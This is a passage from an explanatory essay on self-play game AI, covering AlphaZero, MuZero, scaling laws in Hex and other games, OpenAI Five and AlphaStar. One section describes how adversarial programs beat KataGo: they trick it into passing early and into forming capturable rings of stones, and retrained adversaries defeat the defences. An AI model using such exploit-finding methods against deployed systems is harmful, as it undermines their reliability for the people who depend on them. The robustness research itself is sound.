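| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | not stated | 3,055 |

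Without search, the network was a little weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui. Search added 2,130 Elo points. With a gap that large, the weaker side is expected to score about one point in 200,000 games. The network had also learned from search throughout training, so search contributed to the last row of the table as well.

To compare self-play with human data, the researchers trained a network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server. This network predicted the expert move in 60.4 per cent of test positions, a record at the time. It started out stronger than the self-taught program and remained better at predicting professional moves and results, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. Predicting expert moves is therefore different from playing well, and in Go it turned out to be unnecessary for superhuman play.

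That experiment doesn't show that human data does harm, because the human-trained network didn't also train by self-play. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it started from human games and then continued with the same reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero. It ended 327 points below Zero. But Master also used handcrafted features and the older simulated games, so the effect of the human examples alone remains unknown.

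Network design mattered too. The researchers trained four networks on the same self-play games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network (one with shortcuts between layers, which make deep networks easier to train) added more than 600 Elo points. Combining policy and value in one network added about another 600. Neither change used knowledge of Go, but people invented both, and together they added more than half as many Elo points as the search did. A forecast based only on hardware would have wrongly favored the 48-TPU program.

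AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what human players know. It found several standard corner sequences, or *joseki*, and later shifted to variations that professionals had not known. It learned to handle ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early. The new variations are fairly direct evidence against interpolation in the methodological sense, because the program started from random play and saw no human games, yet found sound moves that experts had missed over centuries.

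### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with changes described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Because a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original, AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions from each one it played. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero did not add positions this way. It also allowed for draws and updated one network continuously instead of holding contests between old and new ones. The researchers trained a separate network for each game.

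*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) gives the fullest account of the results. AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, and it overtook Stockfish at chess after 4 hours. These short times required 5,000 TPUs just to generate games. A single TPU would need more than two years to generate the games from those 4 hours of chess training, and nearly 180 years for the 13 days of Go.

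AlphaZero searched more selectively than Stockfish, examining about 60,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told VentureBeat that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision, and that AlphaZero was a thousand times more efficient than conventional programs in its amount of "brute force calculation". The thousandfold reduction applies to positions, not compute, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's handwritten formula did.

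#### The dispute over the chess match

The December 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a comment printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers's report for Chess.com. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not use its methods for saving time for critical moments. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran 64 parallel threads, more than its developers had ever tested properly, with too little memory for positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought the "4 hours" of training misleading because of the hardware used. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero was in effect running on a supercomputer and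 Stockfish on something like a laptop.

The evaluation in *Science* answered most of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship it had won. According to ChessBase, it also had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and tables of solved endgames. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, although *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that the book let Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. AlphaZero still outscored the standard Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

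Romstad was right about the draws, however. Their share rose from 72 to 84 per cent, and AlphaZero's score fell from 64 to 57 per cent. By the Elo formula, its lead shrank from about 100 points to about 52. The better conditions probably explain much of the drop, though the two matches also differed in other ways. The programs also still ran on different hardware, because Stockfish could not use TPUs, and the two kinds of chip cannot be compared exactly. The dispute affects estimates of AlphaZero's lead over a conventional program, but hardly affects the comparison with people, since both programs were far stronger than any human.

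In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 46 per cent when it had a hundredth of Elmo's time. In Go, it won 61 per cent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, although AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetry.

### What the designers built in

DeepMind described these programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats any system's ability as a function of its experience and its built-in algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing a problem. A true blank slate would have no built-in knowledge or representations and only a minimal learning algorithm. AlphaGo Zero started with much more, because its programmers built in the tree search, the rules, the shape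 of the board, the use of symmetry, and convolution.

Marcus contrasted this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had neither the rules nor a tree search and started from the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that system on Go, failed, and not reported it. He argued that if the system could not have mastered Go unaltered, AlphaGo owed part of its superiority to the additional structure. His guess was reasonable, but he had no experiment to support it.

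People mostly agree on the facts and argue over what to call the result. Silver and colleagues themselves list the rules, the scoring system, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge that someone would have to replace for a different game. Within a year, AlphaZero had shown that the symmetries weren't essential. The rules are more important, because each simulation uses them to determine which position follows a move and who has won.

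DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in 2019, tested whether the search needs the rules of the game. MuZero searches in a model that it learns. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, called an internal state. A second part takes an internal state and a move, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. A third gives the policy and value for an internal state, as in AlphaZero. The tree search works as before, except that it moves from one internal state to the next without using the rules. The internal states don't have to reproduce the board. During training, MuZero follows a real sequence of moves through its model, and the training adjusts all three parts together so that the predicted policies, values and rewards match the search probabilities and the outcomes of actual play.

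MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games with the same algorithm. A program can therefore reach superhuman strength at Go without anyone building the rules into its search, so one of the larger items on Marcus's list was dispensable. But MuZero did not learn entirely from scratch. In board games, a separate program enforced the rules during self-play, supplied the list of legal moves in the current position, and determined the winner. People had also designed the tree search, the convolutions and the grid-shaped input.

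The methods still built into the programs are mostly general, and Sutton would count them among the "meta-methods" that researchers should supply. Marcus agreed that the programs worked extremely well, and even saw them as close to his own preferred design, which combines a learning network with older techniques such as tree search. His argument shows that the programs did not start from a blank slate, but it does little to weaken Sutton's claim.

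He also raised a problem that MuZero does not solve. A person who knows Go can say whether a position is symmetrical, try to lose territory on purpose, or play on a board of another size, but AlphaGo Zero could do none of this without retraining. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, similarly notes that an AlphaZero network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The training method works for many games, but it produces networks that each play only one game well. In its own article on AlphaZero, DeepMind conceded that AI systems that are very skilled at a task often fail at a slightly modified version of it.

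### How an amateur's opponent beat KataGo

DeepMind tested AlphaZero's robustness by starting matches from common human openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from all of them. Stockfish was designed to play good chess, whereas Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to exploit a particular program.

Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu released it in 2019. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, with several additions that reduce the compute needed for training. There was little doubt that it was superhuman. An early version had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and later networks were stronger.

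During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could also run copies of KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the network's parameters. In normal self-play a program learns from both sides of the board, but here the adversary learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed KataGo. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since an untrained adversary would lose every game, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

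The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead. Because this could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and trained a new adversary.

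The second adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It leads KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time, and the adversary captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. Against the version that could no longer pass early, this adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough by the researchers' estimate to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Against the ordinary version with 10 million simulations per move, it still won 72 per cent. More search reduced the problem, but very inefficiently, since 10 million is about 2,400 times as many simulations.

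The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It could also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against, so the flaw is probably not confined to one program or team. Timbers and colleagues, working at the same time on a private copy of AlphaZero, trained an opponent that won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move.

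People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the method by studying games played by the adversary program that had found the weakness. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that he had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play.

#### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, the researchers repeatedly trained a new adversary and then retrained the program against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolution was the cause. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, most often with another version of the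 ring.

KataGo's network of December 2023, which had already trained on the attack, lost 65 per cent of its games to a retrained adversary at 4,096 simulations per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that adversary and another to the training data. The researchers then trained a new adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations per move. These rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the defences may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. People handle all these shapes easily, but the program did not learn the general fact that a ring of stones can run out of liberties.

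### What the failure means for "interpolation" and "superhuman"

The ring attack is good evidence for the objection in its statistical sense. Self-play rarely produces such rings, and KataGo misjudges the position when an opponent steers the game towards one. The network had evidently learned a way of judging whether groups were safe that worked for the positions in its training but failed outside them. The retraining results support this, because the program learned to deal with particular rings more readily than with rings in general.

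KataGo's failure doesn't show that the rest of its play is interpolation in that sense. Nearly all positions after the opening are new to it, and against ordinary opponents it plays them better than any human. Joshua Gans's picture of known points with gaps between them fits quite well, since KataGo's average play is very strong but a few gaps remain wide. The attack has no bearing on the geometric sense, in which almost every new position counts as extrapolation anyway. It also doesn't show that KataGo is interpolating in the methodological sense, because a program with blind spots can still discover new moves.

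The test was arguably unfair, because the attackers could practise millions of times against a copy of KataGo that never learned between games. Lee Sedol might also have weaknesses that such an opponent could find, though nobody can run the experiment. But a professional would surely look more carefully at rings after losing a few of them, and the amateurs who beat the adversary could see the danger that KataGo missed without special preparation.

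A claim of superhuman play therefore needs to specify the opponents. KataGo is superhuman against people who try to play good Go, but not against every opponent. Elo ratings cannot capture this difference because they give each player a single number, which assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. They therefore cannot represent a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

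## Hex: what training compute and search compute each buy

A few very large training runs made AlphaZero superhuman, but it is hard to tell from them how playing strength depends on compute. To find out, Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the AlphaZero algorithm to train many programs to play the board game Hex. He changed only the size of the network and the length of training, so improvements to the algorithm cannot explain why some programs played better than others.

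In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two opposite sides wins. Jones chose Hex because larger boards make the game harder without changing the rules, and because the rules are simple enough to run very fast on a graphics card. A program called MoHex also plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so he could measure how far his programs were from perfect play.

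### How strength rises with training compute

Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The maximum training budget ranged from 10¹² FLOP on the smallest board to 10¹⁷ on the largest. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played those for the same board against each other. Each pair played 1,024 games, with each side moving first in half of them. He calculated Elo ratings from about 700 million games, setting perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

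For each amount of compute, he then took the highest rating that any network had reached. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these best ratings form a similar curve on every board. It starts at a floor, where the programs play no better than at random, rises in a nearly straight line, and ends at a ceiling, where they play perfectly. The rising part fits the formula

Elo = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400

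where C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the number of cells along one side of the board. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. On the 9 by 9 board, it implies that programs begin to improve at about 4 × 10¹² FLOP and reach perfect play at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, more than 4,000 times as much.

Ten times the compute is therefore worth about 500 Elo points, or an expected score of 95 per cent against the weaker program. Doubling the compute adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 151 points, which the Elo formula converts to

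1 / (1 + 10^(−151/400)) = 0.70

A player with twice its opponent's compute should therefore win about 70 per cent of games. Jones says roughly two-thirds, which corresponds to a slope of 400 points.

The lower figure interested Jones because a simple contest produces it. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with 200 wins two times out of three. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope, 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, as the reference for a system that spends extra compute only on more independent attempts. Jones speculated that playing Hex might amount to drawing from a pool of strategies whose size grows with compute, but accepted that the match might be luck. Luck seems more likely, since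 his fitted slope is steeper than 400 and other games have much flatter slopes.

By the formula, each extra cell along the side of the board lowers playing strength by 430 points, and making up for it takes about seven times the training compute. Perfect play on the 9 by 9 board thus takes more than 100,000 times as much compute as on the 3 by 3 board. If the factor of seven held for larger boards, a 13 by 13 board would need 2,400 times as much as the 9 by 9 board, though Jones had no perfect player to test this against. His fitted parameters imply that the compute at which programs start to improve doubles with each step in board size, although he writes that it quadruples.

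Because the curves are so alike, results on small boards predict results on large ones. Jones fitted the formula to boards up to a certain size and compared its predictions with the results on larger boards. The errors were small and shrank exponentially as he added boards to the fit. The best ratings changed smoothly with both compute and board size, without the sudden jump Jones thought might occur if a program hit on a key insight. He warns that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

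### Exchanging training for search

The programs searched 64 positions per move in all these games. Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions without changing the trained networks. On the 9 by 9 board, more search raised strength along the same kind of S-shaped curve as more training. A program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute.

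Training happens once, but search recurs with every move, so replacing training with search does not always save compute. A developer who trains with a tenth of the compute and makes up for it with 15 times as much search saves 90 per cent of the training compute but adds 14 times the original search compute. This reduces the total only if search over the program's whole life would originally have used less than about 6 per cent as much compute as training. A widely used program would exceed that limit, though one built for a single match might not.

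Jones had not expected the two kinds of compute to substitute for each other so easily. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

More training can no longer replace search once the search is down to a single position, because the program then chooses moves using its network alone. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the experiment for the research institute Epoch AI and found that the rate of exchange changes with strength. Ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search well below perfect play, but near perfect play it took 40 times the training to replace about 13 times the search, and at perfect play neither could replace the other. Without more search, larger networks could not take programs much past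 −500 Elo.

The philosopher Toby Ord later applied this exchange rate to language models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. The rate fits quite well with one comparison in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300, about one-fourteenth as many. The comparison covers only one score on one benchmark, and tokens are not the same as search positions.

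The rate in Hex also applies only to opponents of the same kind as the program. In Go, search did much less to fix KataGo's weakness to the ring attack.

### Other board games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They converted Elo ratings into a playing strength γ, defined so that a player with twice the strength of its opponent scores twice as many points. The Elo rating is then 400 · log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law:

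γ ∝ C^α

The exponent α is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. A player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of 2^α / (1 + 2^α).

| Game | α | Elo per tenfold of training compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 520 | 71% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

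Neumann and Gros calculated the Hex exponent from Jones's data, so it differs slightly from his rounded slope. They do not know why Hex is so much steeper. The cause might be the game itself, or that they only widened their networks while Jones also made his deeper. Different training settings could also change the exponents. A forecaster therefore cannot apply the slope measured in one game to another.

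Compute also has to be divided between a larger network and longer training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best network size grew roughly as training compute to the power of 0.62, so the best network for ten times the compute was about four times as large. The best use of a fixed amount of compute was to stop training long before the program stopped improving. If this trend applied to Go and chess, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Neumann and Gros caution that larger games and other network designs may behave differently. A small network also takes less compute to run during play. Still, two programs with the same training compute could differ a good deal in strength if they divide it differently.

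Larger networks sometimes made play worse. In Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from rows of pits, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found the same pattern in checkers and linked it to how often positions occur. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The largest Oware network at first learned to judge early positions, then partly forgot how while it kept improving on late ones. The loss outweighed the gain, because early moves matter more and even a simple search can handle most endings. This explanation is incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem.

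In Connect Four, the networks judged common positions most accurately and rare ones least accurately, although the rare positions usually came later in the game and were far easier for a conventional search program to solve. Larger networks made smaller errors but followed the same pattern. Accuracy therefore depended more on how often a position occurred in training than on how difficult it was. This supports the interpolation objection in its statistical sense, and it fits KataGo's trouble with rings that self-play rarely produces.

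### Games without an opponent

Many reinforcement-learning tasks have a score but no opponent, and the score may rise unevenly as a program learns. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) therefore rated each program by the least training compute needed to match its score. This rating can be used to compare network sizes, but not to predict performance from compute, because the rating is itself an amount of compute.

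*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used Elo instead. The researchers studied Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, both of which generate new layouts automatically. They reserved 1,024 layouts for testing and treated each as a match between two programs, won by the one with the higher score. The programs learned a policy and a value estimate, as AlphaZero does, but did no search.

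The researchers fitted a straight line to the best ratings from training runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then tested it on larger runs. The slopes were 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, close to the slope for Connect Four.

| Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
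| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Raw reward was much harder to predict. In Starpilot, a line through the average reward fitted the smaller runs well but predicted larger ones poorly. In Craftax, such a line did not fit even the smaller runs.

At a hundred times the compute, the Elo predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. This error is modest in terms of results, since a program with the predicted rating would score only 61 per cent against the real one. It is larger relative to the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute. With network sizes chosen using the scaling law, that increase added about 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax, where the predicted gain was 224. Progress in Craftax may have been levelling off, or the chosen network size may not have been the best, since the researchers tried only one size at 10¹⁹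 FLOP.

Results on Craftax were also irregular at small scales. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP but worse at 3 × 10¹⁴. Zheng and colleagues suspect that programs at this stage were giving up fighting to reach the next level, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another would need no extra capacity, so the smaller network would benefit from more practice for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law holds for every reinforcement-learning environment.

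Elo also has a practical drawback, because it ranks programs without measuring what they can do. The largest Craftax run scored 54.0 per cent on the game's benchmark, compared with a previous published best of 20.6 per cent, but nobody could have worked out that score from the predicted rating.

### Conditions that made prediction possible

In all these games, software applies exact rules, so practice requires only compute. The largest Craftax run used 135 billion simulated frames of play, about 34 times as many as the previous record-holder. A robot has to gather much of its experience in the physical world, where each trial takes time and can damage equipment. More compute may add little there if the data doesn't grow with it.

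Each game also has a clear result. *When Agents Slow Down* notes that scores on open-ended tasks lack a stable scale, so ten extra points may mean a much larger improvement at one level than at another. Elo can provide a steadier scale if someone can decide which of two results is better. This is easy in Hex, but two experts may disagree about which of two research plans is better.

In Hex and Connect Four, a perfect player shows the best possible performance, but nobody knows that limit for chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess programs might keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of compute. When performance levels off and the limit is unknown, a forecaster cannot easily tell whether the programs are near that limit or the training method has failed, as it did in Oware.

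To predict performance on large boards from small ones, Jones also needed a series of tasks whose difficulty rose in equal steps. Mathematics and programming problems vary in difficulty, but there is no measure of it as simple as the width of a board. A forecaster without such a series can still fit a line to small training runs on the task itself, as Zheng and colleagues did, but only if small runs make measurable progress on it.

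## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: self-play in harder games, and the question of human data

Board games suit self-play because both players see the whole board, a game lasts a few hundred moves at most, and exact rules let a program search ahead. The video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II are much less suited to it. In 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five nevertheless played Dota 2 at a professional level, and DeepMind's AlphaStar did the same in StarCraft II. OpenAI Five learned without any human games, while AlphaStar started from almost a million of them.

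### What makes these games harder

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and buying items. The team that destroys the main building in the other base wins. StarCraft II usually has two players, who gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. Each chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and require different strategies.

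In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and have to guess the rest. They also make far more decisions than in a board game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports about 20,000 in a 45-minute game of Dota 2, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each decision, compared with about 250 in Go. In StarCraft II, an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that this gives about 10²⁶ possible actions.

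StarCraft strategies can also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. An early attack may beat a player who spends everything on the economy, a careful defence may beat the early attack, and the player who spends on the economy may outgrow the careful defender. A program that trains only against its latest version can go round this cycle indefinitely, forgetting and relearning each strategy.

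### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five used one neural network with about 159 million parameters, and five copies of it played the five heroes. The network had a memory that carried information from one step to the next, which matters when most of the map is out of sight. About seven times a second, it received some 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see. From these it computed a value estimate and a probability for each action, and the program sampled an action from those probabilities. It did not search ahead, so its ability to anticipate the results of an action came entirely from training.

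The training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). After a stretch of play, it compares the rewards that followed each action with what the value estimate had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, A. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by increasing the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the game, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a probability of 0.10 turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the score, but raising it further does not. This limits how much a few lucky games can change the policy at once.

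The result of a game gives little information about which of its 20,000 decisions were good. OpenAI's researchers therefore also rewarded events during the game, such as killing enemy heroes and collecting resources, and subtracted the other team's rewards. They chose these rewards at the start from their own knowledge of the game, and Berner and colleagues report that they were important for successful training. Heroes bought items and learned abilities in an order set by hand-written rules. The latest version played itself in 80 per cent of training games and older versions in the rest, which gives some protection against cycles.

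Training gave less weight to rewards further in the future, with an effective horizon of about three minutes at first. When the researchers extended the horizon of a skilled version to between 6 and 12 minutes, it won more games. PPO could therefore link an action to results thousands of steps later, which many people had doubted existing methods could do. OpenAI (2019) wrote that its team had expected to need more sophisticated algorithms but found that they mainly needed scale.

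### What the compute bought

By the time of its best-known match, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. This figure covers only the compute used to adjust the network, which made up roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Most of the rest went on playing the games. OpenAI estimated that the system played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months.

An earlier version had lost to professionals in August 2018. OpenAI attributed the later success to eight times as much training compute, and reported that the new version won 99.9 per cent of games against the old one. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of 1,200 points, more than twice the gain per tenfold increase in compute that Jones measured in Hex. But the old version was at a disadvantage because it had to play an updated Dota 2 that it had never trained on. The researchers had also changed the network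 and its inputs between versions.

A later experiment better separates the effects of compute and engineering. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the researchers made more than twenty major changes to the network, its inputs and the game, carrying the trained network over each time. They then trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won more than 98 per cent of its games against it. Much of the original compute had in effect gone into finding out how to train the program. Berner and colleagues say they could not have run the second experiment without the lessons of the first.

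Adding hardware also shortened training less than proportionally. In early training, processing eight times as much data per step let the program reach a given skill level about 2.5 times sooner, so it used about three times as much compute in total. Data quality mattered even more. Using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning.

### The champions and the public

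On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, 2–0. An equally strong team would win both games a quarter of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence that the program was better. The game was also reduced to 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded the items that let a player control several units at once. The researchers had tried training the program with 25 heroes, but after several weeks it played the added heroes at about the level of the top 5 per cent of players, which is below professional standard.

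The program also received all its information at once as exact numbers, while a person has to look around the map and click on things to find it. Berner and colleagues doubt that this difference biased the comparison much, but they did not test a version that played from the screen. The program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the typical 250 for humans.

From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play against the program. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4 per cent. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, and without them the rate is 99.0 per cent. Most of these opponents were amateurs, so the rate is better evidence of the program's consistency than of its lead over professionals.

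The 42 losses are more informative, because players compared notes online and looked for weaknesses. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Vice's *We Will Win* that the winning teams slowly built up resources, never accepted a fair fight, and exploited the parts of the program that followed fixed rules. Another useful tactic was split-pushing, in which a team attacks along several paths at once instead of meeting the enemy in one place. According to ONE Esports, one team used it consistently to win ten games in a row, which is nearly a quarter of the 42 losses.

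OpenAI Five preferred large group fights, and it practised against copies of itself, so its opponents probably preferred them too. If so, the split-pushing team had found a kind of play that self-play rarely covers, like the rings that defeat KataGo. But the weakness looks milder than KataGo's. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the winners an average rating of 6,500, when about 5,000 puts a player in the top 5 per cent. The program that beats KataGo, by contrast, can be beaten by amateurs. Still, the public had only four days to play OpenAI Five, and nobody reported training an adversary against it as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

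However, some evidence suggests that the program's skill extended beyond its training conditions. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play on a team with people without further training, which surprised its developers. OpenAI supported this finding with testers' impressions but gave no win rates for mixed teams.

### AlphaStar's start from human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate people by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, which listed the first 20 buildings and units and everything the player produced during the game. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Without any reinforcement learning, the network was rated above 84 per cent of the players on the official server.

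Reinforcement learning then improved the program, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Human games continued to influence it through a penalty that applied whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

The researchers used human data in this way because new strategies are hard to find by accident. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them before it has learned to use them well. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions the new strategy needs to work. People have already found that aircraft can work, and using their games in training keeps the program trying aircraft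 until it has learned to use them.

### The league

To deal with cycles, DeepMind trained twelve programs together for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies of them. This collection, called the league, grew to almost 900 players. Each race had one main agent, the program DeepMind wanted to make strong, and three exploiters meant to find weaknesses.

A main agent spent 35 per cent of its games on ordinary self-play and half on past members of the league. The chance that agent A would meet a past player B was proportional to

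(1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ

where p determines how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, a player that A beats 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.01, and one that A beats half the time has a weight of 0.25. A therefore meets the second player 25 times as often, and never meets a player it always beats. The remaining games were mostly against past exploiters and players that the agent could no longer beat.

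For each race, one exploiter trained only against the main agents. Once it beat them in more than 70 per cent of games, or reached its time limit, a copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the agent trained to imitate humans. Each race's other two exploiters trained to find strategies that would beat the whole league. An exploiter could be a poor player overall, like the program that beats KataGo, but here the main agents kept learning from their defeats.

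The league did produce cycles of three players, each beating the next at least 70 per cent of the time. The researchers counted about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer versions of the main agents consistently beat older ones.

### Speed, camera and rank

A computer can win at StarCraft by issuing orders faster than any human can. In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. However, it played under looser speed limits and did not have to move a camera around the map. A prototype that did have to use a camera then lost to Komincz.

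For the 2019 tests, DeepMind limited the program to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and made it choose which part of the map to view. The program took about 110 milliseconds to carry out an action, and it decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. Wünsch called the conditions very fair, though he co-wrote the paper. In a separate test, allowing more actions made the program slightly weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it then practised handling units quickly at the expense of varied strategies.

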